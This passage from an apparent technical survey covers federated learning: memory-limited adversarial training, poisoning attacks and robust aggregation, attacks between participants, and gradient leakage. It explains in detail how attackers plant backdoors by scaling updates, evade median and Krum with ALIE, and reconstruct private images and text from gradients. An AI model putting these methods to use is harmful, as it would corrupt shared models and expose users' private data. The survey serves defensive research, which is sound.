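Networks that are both accurate and robust tend to be large. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared small networks with networks that need five times the memory. On CIFAR-10, the larger network raised clean accuracy from 66.57% to 79.74%, but robust accuracy only from 54.33% to 56.76%. On Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes, clean accuracy rose from 25.64% to 46.56% and robust accuracy from 13.49% to 19.76%.

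Too little memory is a harder limit than a slow processor, because the device cannot train the network at all unless it swaps data between memory and storage. Adversarial training requires more swapping because every attack step passes through the whole network again. For example, Tang and colleagues put the memory needed to train VGG16, a 16-layer image network, at 302 MB. Suppose a device has 60 MB free and reads the missing 242 MB from storage at 1.5 GB per second, once for each forward and backward pass. Each read takes 0.16 seconds. With PGD-10, which has ten attack steps followed by one training step, reading adds up to 1.8 seconds per batch, not counting computation.

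Methods that save memory in ordinary federated training help only partly with adversarial training. *FTTE* (2025) notes that a device can discard activations and recompute them later, but the extra computation makes slow clients even slower. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) compresses the running values of Adam, a common optimiser, to less than a third of their size, but does not compress the activations. In *Energy and Memory-Efficient Federated Learning With Ordered Layer Freezing* (2025), weak devices train only the top layers, so the backward pass can stop early. Adversarial training would lose part of that saving, because computing an attack on the pixels requires passing the gradient back through the frozen layers to the image.

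### FADE: one module per device in each round

In FADE, Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking the middle of the network directly. A round has four steps:

1. Each device uses a division of the network into modules of consecutive layers that fits its resources. A gateway might treat the whole network as one module, while a camera divides it into four.
2. The device picks one of its modules at random and downloads it. It also computes the features that enter the module, which are the outputs of the earlier layers on its own images.
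3. The device attaches a small auxiliary model, a single linear layer that predicts the class from the module's output. It runs PGD on the incoming features, then adjusts the module and the linear layer to lower the loss.
4. The server averages each layer over the devices that trained it in that round.

Both the attack and the weight update stay inside one module, so the backward pass never goes beyond it. But the module learns to help its own linear layer, not the later layers that will use its output in the finished network. If l is the loss of the whole network and l_m the loss at the auxiliary layer, the mismatch is the difference between their gradients for the module's weights. FADE's analysis bounds it:

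‖∇l − ∇l_m‖ ≤ ‖∂z/∂w‖ · √(2(c + c′)(β + β′))

Here z is the module's output and w its weights. c and c′ bound how much a perturbation of z can change each loss, and β and β′ bound how sharply each loss curves. If both losses are nearly flat around z, both gradients are close to zero and cannot differ much. FADE therefore flattens the local loss with weight decay, a penalty λ‖θ‖² on the auxiliary layer's weights θ. Too large a penalty pulls the model away from a good solution, and clean accuracy drops quickly. The best λ ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 depending on the dataset, the federated algorithm and the number of modules, so engineers would have to tune it again for each new system.

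Tang and colleagues tested FADE with 100 clients holding non-IID data. When every client trained the whole of an 11-layer network adversarially on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 64.73% and robust accuracy 33.27%. When only 20% did so and the rest trained normally, robust accuracy fell to 19.22%. FADE let the other 80% train modules adversarially instead, which gave a robust accuracy of 32.22% with two modules and 29.33% with four. In both cases, clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of full adversarial training. Training and testing used the same attack, PGD-10, so a stronger one would probably lower robust accuracy.

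FADE reports that splitting a model into four modules reduces memory by more than 70%, and that its method reduces computation by 50% to 75%. But the memory figure counts only the parameters a device loads, not the activations, which can take up most of the space. In FedProphet's breakdown of VGG16, the first two layers have fewer than 40,000 weights, which take up about 0.15 MB, yet training them as a module needs 55.8 MB. FADE's computation figure covers the adversarial training of the module, but a device also has to run the earlier layers to produce the module's input. All the experiments ran on one server with a single graphics card, so they give no running times for edge devices.

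### FedProphet: one module after another

FedProphet, by several of the same researchers, also divides the network into modules but trains them in order, a method called cascade learning. All selected clients train the first module until it converges. The server then freezes it, and the clients train the second module on its outputs. As in FADE, each module has a temporary linear output layer, and the clients run PGD on the module's input features.

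For the whole network to be robust, a small change to the image must not grow into a large change deeper inside. Suppose that an attacked input shifts a module's output by Δ. Training has limited the resulting rise in the local loss to c, but this limits Δ only if large shifts always raise the loss. Strong convexity guarantees that they do: the loss must curve upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature μ. If g is the size of the loss gradient at the unshifted output, then

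‖Δ‖ ≤ g/μ + √(2c/μ + g²/μ²)

With g = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the limit is 0.56 for μ = 1 and 1.38 for μ = 0.25. The next module can then train against shifts of that size, and so on to the final output.

FADE uses the same inequality and assumes that a linear layer with the usual classification loss is strongly convex. Tang and colleagues point out in FedProphet that this loss is only convex, because it stays the same when features shift in directions that the linear layer ignores. They add the term (μ/2)‖z‖² to the local loss, which penalises large features z and makes the loss strongly convex.

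In practice, this proof guarantees little. The main experiments use μ = 0.00001. If the curvature comes from the added term alone and c is 0.1, the formula allows shifts of 141 or more. Raising μ from zero to 0.00001 increased robust accuracy only slightly, and values of 0.0001 or more could make training diverge. The clients also do not train against the worst-case shift, because perturbations that large reduce accuracy too much.

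The server sets the perturbation size by trial and error. It takes the average of the largest shifts that clients measured at the previous module's output and multiplies it by a factor that can begin at 0.3. During training, it compares the current ratio of clean to robust accuracy with the ratio at the end of the previous module. If the current ratio is more than 5% higher, the server raises the factor by 0.1 to put more weight on robustness. If it is more than 5% lower, the server reduces the factor. For example, if the previous module finished at 70% clean and 50% robust accuracy, a ratio of 1.4, and the current one is at 75% and 50%, a ratio of 1.5, the server raises the factor. The clients report these accuracies, and a dishonest client could falsify them.

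The server also assigns work according to each client's hardware. In a synchronous round it has to wait for the slowest client, and peak speeds in the CIFAR-10 device pool differ by a factor of 37. A faster client with enough memory trains later modules together with the current one, as long as this takes no longer than the slowest client takes to train the current module alone. For example, when clients are training the first VGG16 module, one that is three times as fast as the slowest could train the first two modules together.

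The table compares FedProphet with federated adversarial training of the whole network, in which devices swap data to storage when they run out of memory. Training used PGD-10 attacks and testing used PGD-20, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Weak devices are more common in the unbalanced settings.

| Setting | Whole network: clean | Whole network: robust | FedProphet: clean | FedProphet: robust | Speed-up |
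|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 79.74% | 56.76% | 77.79% | 59.22% | 2.4× |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 79.74% | 56.76% | 76.47% | 59.51% | 1.9× |
| Caltech-256, balanced | 46.56% | 19.76% | 45.04% | 19.74% | 10.8× |
| Caltech-256, unbalanced | 46.56% | 19.76% | 43.39% | 14.93% | 7.7× |

FedProphet preserves robustness in three of the four settings but loses about a quarter of it on Caltech-256 when weak devices are common. The best of the other memory-saving methods tested reached 54.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.87% on Caltech-256 in the balanced settings.

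The claimed 80% memory reduction is theoretical and follows from the experimental design. The researchers set the smallest client's memory at about 20% of what the whole network needs (60 of 302 MB for CIFAR-10, 224 of 1,130 MB for Caltech-256) and divided the network into parts that fit.

The speed-ups come from simulated devices. Tang and colleagues took speeds, memory sizes and storage bandwidths from device specifications and assumed that other applications leave only 0 to 20% of the memory free. The pool for Caltech-256 includes desktop and laptop graphics cards with 8 or 16 GB, so an 8 GB card is assumed to have 0.8 GB free on average. That is too little for the whole network, so the baseline has to swap data to and from storage. The speed-up would be smaller on devices with more free memory.

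FedProphet also needs more communication. Whole-network training ran for 500 rounds, whereas FedProphet allows up to 500 rounds for each of its seven modules, though it can stop a module early. The extra communication matters for a fleet whose vehicles connect only at night. FedProphet also doesn't work well on a difficult task if every client is weak. When all clients trained only one module at a time on Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell to 14.67% and robust accuracy to 7.93%.

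### Leaving adversarial training to capable devices

In FedRBN, a method from Hong and colleagues, only devices with enough computing resources for adversarial training carry it out, and the server passes some of the resulting robustness to the rest. The method uses batch normalisation layers, like those that SAFE keeps on each client. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances in these layers, so each model keeps a separate set of statistics for each.

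A weak device doesn't generate attacked images, so it cannot compute the second set of statistics. The server estimates that set from the capable devices, giving more weight to those whose clean statistics resemble the weak device's. The weak device then trains on clean images with both sets, holding the estimated one fixed so that the other weights adjust to it. This takes about twice the computation of ordinary training, compared with eight times for seven-step PGD.

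On digit images in five styles, accuracy under the PGD-7 attack was 62.0% when all 50 users trained adversarially and 55.8% when 20% did. With 20% training adversarially, accuracy was 41.9% without the borrowed statistics or the extra training, and 51.0% with the borrowed statistics alone. On DomainNet, a set of larger images in styles such as sketches and photographs, the borrowed statistics alone did not help, and the full method reached 28.1% when 20% of users trained adversarially.

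Later tests on other datasets gave mixed results. The table compares adversarial training by every client with FedRBN when only some clients have the resources for it. For the FADE and FedProphet tests, the first column shows results from a different method than FedRBN.

| Dataset and test | Capable clients | All clients train adversarially | FedRBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Hong and colleagues | 20% | 62.0% | 55.8% |
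| DomainNet, Hong and colleagues | 20% | 35.7% | 28.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FADE tests | 20% | 82.92% | 62.14% |
| CIFAR-10, FADE tests | 20% | 57.28% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, FedProphet tests | Depends on simulated memory | 56.76% | 42.88% |
| Caltech-256, FedProphet tests | Depends on simulated memory | 19.76% | 3.14% |

The FADE tests favoured FedRBN by assuming a detector that always chose the right statistics for clean and attacked images. Even with this advantage, FedRBN's accuracy on Caltech-256 was 78.38% on clean images but 0% under AutoAttack. An operator who looked only at clean accuracy would therefore choose the least robust model in that comparison.

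FedRBN saves computation but not memory, because every weak device still trains the whole network. It also sends statistics about each client's data to the server. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these statistics could leak private information and suggest adding noise, but do not test that fix.

### Time and energy on physical boards

*Lorica*, a 2025 successor to these methods, includes timings on real hardware. It freezes the weights of a pre-trained vision transformer, a large type of image network, and adds pairs of thin matrices beside them. It trains only one matrix of each pair and a classifier that stays on the client. For the largest network, this reduces the trainable weights from 292 million to about 1.15 million.

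The tests included a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer board used in vehicles. With the largest network, ordinary federated adversarial training took 2,410 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) and Lorica took 1,380. Memory use fell from 11.43 GB to 5.37 GB. Lorica trained more than 99% fewer weights but reduced the time by only 43%, because each attack step still runs through the entire network. The main experiments used 50 rounds of five epochs for this network, which would take about four days on this board with Lorica.

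The Orin in this test has 32 GB of memory, far more than a typical camera or sensor. The effect of training only the added matrices also depends on the type of network. It lowered robust accuracy from 54.36% to 46.73% in a preliminary test on ResNet18, a smaller and older design, but raised it from 53.28% to 57.28% on the smallest transformer.

Energy measurements on edge boards mostly cover ordinary training. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) measured one epoch of training on a Jetson Orin Nano by reading the board's power sensors once per second, and included the board's idle power. At the board's 15-watt setting, an hour of ordinary training uses up to 15 watt-hours. If seven-step adversarial training takes eight times as long, it would use up to 120 watt-hours. However, energy use does not always follow running time. *Accelerated Training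 on Low-Power Edge Devices* (2025), which measured consumption on a Jetson Nano, notes that the fastest configuration does not always use the least energy.

The Orin Nano was included for comparison with a cheaper arrangement, in which a 1.5-watt accelerator runs the frozen layers and the main processor trains only the final classifier. This arrangement does not suit adversarial training against altered images, because generating those images with PGD requires a gradient back through the frozen layers to the pixels, and an accelerator built for inference runs only the forward pass.

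## Attacks by participants and robust aggregation

Every client in federated learning receives a copy of the shared model and sends updates that change it. A malicious client can send updates that damage the training, and it can study its copy to prepare inputs that cause errors on other clients' devices. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists corrupting local updates and observing the shared model among the things an adversarial participant can do. Servers can limit harmful updates with robust aggregation, which combines updates by a rule that gives extreme values little influence, but this has no effect on what a client does with its copy.

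### Sign-flipping and model replacement

In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training data, for example by swapping labels, and lets the client's software train as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send the server any model update.

In sign-flipping, the simplest form of model poisoning, a client trains honestly and then multiplies its update by −1. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data would each move a weight by +1.0, but three flip the sign. The average is (7 − 3)/10 = +0.4, so training still moves in the right direction but more slowly. To reverse the direction, each of the three would have to send a number below −2.33.

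Model replacement uses such scaling to plant a backdoor. Let G be the current shared model and X a model that the attacker has trained to read any stop sign with a yellow square as "80 km/h". With K equally weighted clients, the attacker sends

G + K · (X − G)

Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor attack on federated learning in 2018. The attacker trains a backdoored model and magnifies its difference from the current global model before submitting the update. Late in training, the honest clients return models close to the global one, so the average comes out close to the attacker's model. With 100 clients, the attacker has to magnify its change a hundredfold, which makes the update conspicuous. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a term to its training loss that keeps the new weights close to the old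 ones.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one such client, a result that *GuardFed* (2025) restates. The two-vehicle example of federated averaging showed why, since vehicle B could bring about any average it wanted. Robust rules are therefore not linear. For n clients, of which the server expects m to be malicious, the best-known rules are:

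- **Median:** for each weight, take the middle value among the clients' updates.
- **Trimmed mean:** for each weight, drop the m largest and m smallest values and average the rest.
- **Krum:** for each client's complete update, add up the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, then use only the update with the lowest total.

Suppose five clients propose to change a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −20. The mean is −16/5 = −3.2, so one client has reversed the direction of training. The median is 1.0. With m = 1, the trimmed mean drops −20 and 1.1 and gives 2.9/3, or about 0.97. Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest other updates, and returns the update with the lowest score. An update of 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 and −20 scores about 878, so Krum returns 1.0.

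Multi-Krum repeats Krum's selection and averages several updates. Norm bounding takes less computation and scales down any update whose length exceeds a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 2, the −20 becomes −2 and the mean is 0.4, so the attacker still slows training but cannot reverse it. Median, trimmed mean and Krum compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server.

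### Why small coordinated shifts survive

These rules work well against −20 because it lies far from the other values. Now suppose five honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0, and two attackers both send 0.6.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.2 / 7 | 0.89 |
| Median | Middle of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean, m = 2 | (0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 3 | 0.80 |
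| Krum, m = 2 | Lowest total distance, 0.04 | 0.60 |

All three robust rules give results further from 1.0 than the plain average. The attackers' values are identical to an honest one, so they can't be identified as false, and the rules discard or ignore honest values at the other end of the range.

Baruch and colleagues exploited this weakness in an attack known as ALIE, after the title of their paper. The attackers first train honestly and use their own updates to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of everyone's updates for each weight. They then all send μ + zσ, with z small enough that some honest clients lie even further out. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are malicious, so they need two honest workers beyond their own value to make a majority of 26. They choose z = 1.75 because about 96% of a normal distribution lies below that point. This is slightly optimistic,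 since only about one of the 26 honest workers should lie beyond 1.75σ, but it makes little difference because the median still falls at or next to the highest honest values.

With 10 malicious workers out of 50, the same formula gives z = 0.46. Such a shift can also defeat Krum. If weights vary independently between honest clients, the squared distance between two honest updates averages 2σ² per weight. The average between a malicious update and an honest one is only (1 + 0.46²)σ², or about 1.21σ², and the distance between two malicious updates is zero. The malicious update is therefore closer to its neighbours than any honest one is, so Krum selects it.

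Baruch and colleagues report that corrupting 20% of workers was enough to reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. To plant a backdoor, the attackers search within the same range for weights that produce the wrong label on the trigger. This worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models without hurting their ordinary accuracy. The analysis assumes that workers' data are IID. On non-IID data, honest updates spread more widely, so attackers can shift their updates further, because ALIE measures the shift in standard deviations.

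### Honest clients that look like attackers

If the −20 in the five-client example were instead +3.0 from an honest vehicle in a region where the signs look different, the mean would be 1.4, but the median and Krum would return 1.0 and the trimmed mean about 1.03. The model would learn almost nothing from the only vehicle that has seen those signs. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) say that this kind of variation undermines robust aggregation.

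How much accuracy is lost depends heavily on the aggregation rule. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, trimmed mean and norm bounding all reached 86.6% accuracy. Multi-Krum reached 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum, which uses one client's update per round, reached only 46.9%. The few clients with unusual data can lose more accuracy than the average shows.

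### FedTether

Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, proposes a rule for small edge devices that leaves unusual clients alone unless they are clear outliers. In each round, the server:

1. computes the median of the updates, weight by weight;
2. calculates each client's squared distance eᵢ from that median, over all weights;
3. converts the distance to a score zᵢ = (eᵢ − median(e)) / s, where s measures how much the distances vary and is at least half the median distance;
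4. multiplies the client's usual FedAvg weight by exp(−β · max(0, zᵢ − 3)), with β = 2 in the fixed version, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

Scores up to 3 fall in a "dead zone" and carry no penalty. If every client's score is in this zone, the result is identical to FedAvg's. In the example with −20, the malicious client scores almost 30,000, so its weight drops to zero and the result is the honest clients' average of 1.0.

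The main test used CIFAR-10 with ten clients holding non-IID data, three of them malicious. The figures are averages over five runs. In the Gaussian attack, the malicious clients replace their updates with large random noise. RFA is an existing method based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

| Rule | ALIE-style | Sign-flipping | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
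| FedAvg | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| RFA | 60.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether (fixed β) | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

Al-Masri concludes that every baseline fails under at least one attack, while FedTether ranks near the top under all of them. With four attackers using the ALIE-style attack, FedTether kept 56.6% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for the median and 14.8% for Multi-Krum. In a larger test, 15 of 50 clients were malicious and 20 clients took part in each round. FedTether reached 60.1% accuracy, FedAvg 61.2%, trimmed mean 51.0% and Multi-Krum 22.5%.

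The failures range from FedAvg, which falls to guessing under Gaussian noise, to RFA, which ties with FedTether under two attacks and trails it by 7.6 points under the third. Trimmed mean also collapses under Gaussian noise, probably because the test trimmed fewer than three values at each end. Trimming three would have prevented three attackers from pushing the result outside the range of honest values. The heavy losses of the median and Multi-Krum in the first column must come mostly from the attack, rather than from the standing penalty for robust rules on non-IID data to which Al-Masri also attributes the weaker results. Under Gaussian noise, with data just as varied, both rules came within about a point of FedTether.

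The ALIE-style attack is also weaker than the original. Its attackers do not coordinate, observe other updates or adapt to the defence, whereas the original ALIE gets its strength from many clients sending the same value. FedTether's dead zone always includes squared distances up to 2.5 times the median, so a client can be 1.58 times as far out as a typical one and keep full weight. Al-Masri argues that one such client can do only limited harm, and leaves colluding attackers who shift the median to future work.

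In the seven-client example, the two attackers move the median from 1.0 to 0.8. FedTether then gives them full weight, treats the honest values 1.2 and 1.4 as outliers, and returns 0.72, which is worse than the result of plain averaging. The example exaggerates the problem because it uses a single model parameter, while FedTether adds up distances over the whole model, where honest clients tend to be about equally far from the median. Still, the published tests do not establish how well FedTether resists coordinated attackers.

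### How many clients an attacker can control

Tests with 20 to 50% malicious clients are common, but Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that they are a poor guide to real deployments. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. The researchers consider 0.1% of clients a practical limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into devices and staying there undetected. An attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the app as it changes, and could probably make more money by using the same phones for bank fraud.

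Selecting clients at random makes the attack even harder. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, a malicious client takes part in about one round in 200.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust at realistic levels of attack, but their evidence is uneven. In their introduction, they report that model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy on the FE-MNIST characters from 83.4% to 73.4%, but in their results section they give the loss as about two points. They also define accuracy under attack as the model's highest accuracy in any round. Against plain averaging, their attacker sends enormous updates that stop all further learning once the server selects a malicious client. The best round may therefore come before the attack, and a server that kept only the latest model could end up with a ruined one.

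Their case for simple defences is stronger. With 1% of clients malicious, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings when the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two rules. Norm bounding takes about as much computation as averaging, whereas Krum compares every pair of updates. Capping the amount of data each client may use was also highly effective against data poisoning.

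*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports tests in which poisoned data on up to 5% of clients had a negligible effect. Poisoned data on 40% of clients still had only a minor effect when each of those clients poisoned a realistic share of its samples, such as a quarter.

Several researchers have replied that the many clients an attacker needs are not hard to obtain. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, assume that an attacker simulates phones on a laptop instead of breaking into real ones. Their attack, PoisonedFL, randomly chooses whether to push each weight up or down, then keeps pushing it that way throughout training. Earlier attacks often changed direction between rounds and partly cancelled themselves out. A hundred equal pushes in random directions typically move a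 weight only about as far as 10 pushes in the same direction. Xie and colleagues report breaking eight defences, in many cases reducing the model to guessing. Their motivating experiment used one fake client for every five genuine ones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that production systems keep fake clients out. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept this for services such as Gboard, but not for every system. They place internet-connected cameras and Wi-Fi routers in a middle category, where an attacker could take over a few devices and use their data to train an image generator. The attacker could then use the generator to give many fake clients realistic data for computing more effective malicious updates.

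Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, propose malware that infects devices and then runs on each without any communication. Every infected device computes an honest update and adds a harmful change, whose size it estimates from the successive shared models it receives. This avoids the cost and risk of coordinating a botnet, and the attack reportedly got past eight defences. But Mouri and colleagues also cite 20% as the share of devices an attacker typically needs, or 200,000 in a system of a million. *BadSampler* (2024) instead tests a data-poisoning attack within the production limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues set.

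The share of malicious participants to assume depends on the deployment. The Gboard argument relies on a huge population of phones with strong security. In a fleet of 200 vehicles, two malicious vehicles make up 1%, and one flaw in their common software could expose all of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor that affects only stop signs with a yellow square can leave overall accuracy unchanged, so their results do not show that a fleet is safe from backdoors.

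### Adversarial inputs from a participant's own copy

Robust aggregation protects training but does not by itself make the finished model resist adversarial inputs. Even a perfect aggregation rule, which removed every harmful update, would leave the model that the honest clients would have trained by themselves, and that model can be easy to fool. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary federated training with honest clients gave a robust accuracy of 0%. Robust aggregation might even hinder adversarial training if only a few powerful devices do that training, because their updates would then be the unusual ones.

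*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) studies participants who attack each other's trained models. The attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter an image until its own copy of the model misclassifies it, then shows the image to another client's device. The attacker crafts the image on its own machine after training, so the server has nothing to detect. Under FedAvg every client has the same model, so the attack is fully white-box unless hardware hides the gradients from clients.

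If clients adapt the shared model to their own data, an attack built on one client's model has to work on another model that differs somewhat. A linear classifier shows why it often does. The attacker shifts each pixel's value in the direction that hurts its own model, and that direction depends only on the sign of the pixel's weight. Suppose all weights have the same size and the victim's weights have the same sign as the attacker's for 90% of the pixels. The shift then hurts the victim on 90% of pixels and helps it on 10%, so the attack keeps 80% of its strength.

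Kim and colleagues divided non-IID data among 40 clients and had every client attack every other using ten-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. They compared FedAvg with purely local training and with FedEM, a personalised method in which clients train together but end up with different models. They also tested an external attacker who took no part in the training and used a separately trained substitute model.

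| Data and training method | Clean | Internal attack | External attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, local only | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CelebA (faces), FedAvg | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA, local only | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| CelebA, FedEM | 81% | 13% | 26% |

An attacker who takes part in training has a clear advantage over an outsider against both FedAvg and FedEM. Local training nearly stops attacks from transferring on CIFAR-10, but the resulting models are too inaccurate to be useful. FedEM is more resistant than FedAvg but less resistant than local training. Kim and colleagues also measured the average distance between clients' decision boundaries for attacked CIFAR-10 images. It was 0 for FedAvg, 4.48 for FedEM and 24.0 for local training, which matches the order of their resistance.

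The pFedDef paper found that adversarial training alone gave only limited protection against participants, since the attacker still has the victim's exact model. pFedDef combines adversarial training with FedEM, so that each client's model is both harder to fool and different from the attacker's. The paper reports at least 60% higher robustness to internal attacks than federated adversarial training. This gain is relative, so an increase from 25% to 40% accuracy under attack would count as 60%. All the attacks tested were untargeted and used gradients.

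In 2026, Xiong and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between clients trained with FedProx, a version of federated learning that penalises local models for moving far from the shared one. The attacker was a current or former client with access only to its own model and data. The tests used four gradient-based attacks, each with 100 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Without a defence, accuracy under attack fell below 1% in every test.

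Attacks transferred somewhat less well between clients with different data, with correlation coefficients above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. Accuracy without a defence still stayed below 1% even on non-IID data, so the difference gave clients no practical protection.

Their defence adds a filter in front of each client's model and trains the model on adversarial examples. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number that gives its strength. A learned mask adjusts these strengths to suppress the patterns that attacks exploit, and the filter rebuilds the image. The table shows results for the larger of two networks, with accuracy under the most damaging of the four attacks. SVHN is a collection of house numbers from street photographs.

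| Data | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked | With filter: clean | With filter: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 85.97% | 78.22% | 86.40% | 82.50% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 74.50% | 45.68% | 77.49% | 54.11% |
| SVHN, IID | 95.69% | 54.90% | 95.50% | 56.48% |
| SVHN, non-IID | 90.75% | 23.22% | 92.00% | 24.99% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. The filter adds 8.4 points on non-IID CIFAR-10 but less than two points on SVHN, where the non-IID model still misclassifies more than two thirds of the attacked images.

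The CIFAR-10 figures for IID data look too high for an attacker who is a current participant. Clients with similar data should have nearly identical models, so such an attacker should do almost as well as a white-box one. In the studies by Tang and colleagues, white-box PGD with the same budget left models from federated adversarial training with at most about 60% accuracy. The attacks in the new tests therefore probably came from a model that was quite different from the victims' models. Xiong and colleagues do not specify whether the attacker's model included the filter. A real participant would receive the filter along with the model and could run PGD through both.

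## What model updates reveal and how that leakage is limited

Robust aggregation protects the shared model from malicious clients, but honest clients also need protection from whoever receives their updates. Clients compute those updates from private data, and in the simplest case the server can recover an image exactly with one division. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues nevertheless write in the background section of their survey that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users".

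### Recovering an input by division

In a fully connected layer, neuron i computes yᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where x is the layer's input, wᵢ the neuron's weights and bᵢ a constant called the bias. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to yᵢ. The gradient for the bias is g, and the gradient for the weights is g · x. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x.

Suppose the input is three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and g = −0.4. The client sends gradients of −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. The server divides the weight gradients by −0.4 and recovers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5.

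When a batch contains two images, the server receives the average of their gradients. If the second image has pixels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 and g = −0.1, the division gives 0.32, 0.74 and 0.46, a blend of four parts of the first image and one part of the second. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, point out that recovery is exact only when a single image activates the neuron. The layer must also be the first in the network, because otherwise the division returns features instead of pixels. Camera models usually begin with convolutional layers, so this method alone rarely recovers an image.

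Other layers leak too. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for each class's bias in the last layer is that class's predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives a stop sign probabilities of 0.2 for "stop", 0.7 for "80 km/h" and 0.1 for "yield", the gradients are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the only negative one marks the true label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that gradients reveal the label in this way for any differentiable model trained with this loss. In a language model, the layer that converts words to numbers has non-zero gradients only for words in the training text, so an update from a keyboard app can reveal which words the user typed.

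### Gradient matching

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, attacked the whole network at once. The attacker starts with a random dummy image x′ and label y′ and looks for

min over x′, y′ of ‖∇L(f_w(x′), y′) − G‖²

G is the gradient the client sent, and ∇L is the gradient the dummy pair (x′, y′) produces with the same weights w. The attacker repeatedly adjusts x′ and y′ to reduce the distance between the two gradients. As in PGD, the weights stay fixed while the image changes.

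Zhu and colleagues recovered nearly exact copies of digits, small photographs and faces, with a mean squared error below 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They also recovered almost complete sentences from the gradients of BERT, a language model. But they had made the image networks easier to attack by replacing the usual ReLU activation with the smoother sigmoid and removing the strides that shrink an image between layers. The weights were also random, as they are before training. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues adapted the attack to ordinary ResNets by matching only the direction of the gradient and penalising noisy images.

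Larger batches make matching harder because the attacker has more pixels to find and can't tell the order of the images. A batch of eight images gives the same gradient in any of 40,320 orders. Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error that includes a term proportional to √(B · C · H · W), for B images with C colour channels, H rows and W columns. Quadrupling the number of images doubles this term, and going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies it by seven. The proof assumes that the matching loss is strongly convex, which is not generally true of deep networks, so the bound suggests a trend but doesn't guarantee privacy.

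Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely a reconstructed image matches the original. A PSNR of 20 decibels (dB) corresponds to a typical pixel error of 10% of the full range, and 14 dB to 20%. In experiments with a batch of four CIFAR-10 images, PSNR was 22.0 dB when their labels all differed and 14.0 dB when they shared one label, because images of one class produce similar gradients. Trained models leaked less than untrained ones. A single image was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from the smaller ResNet-18.

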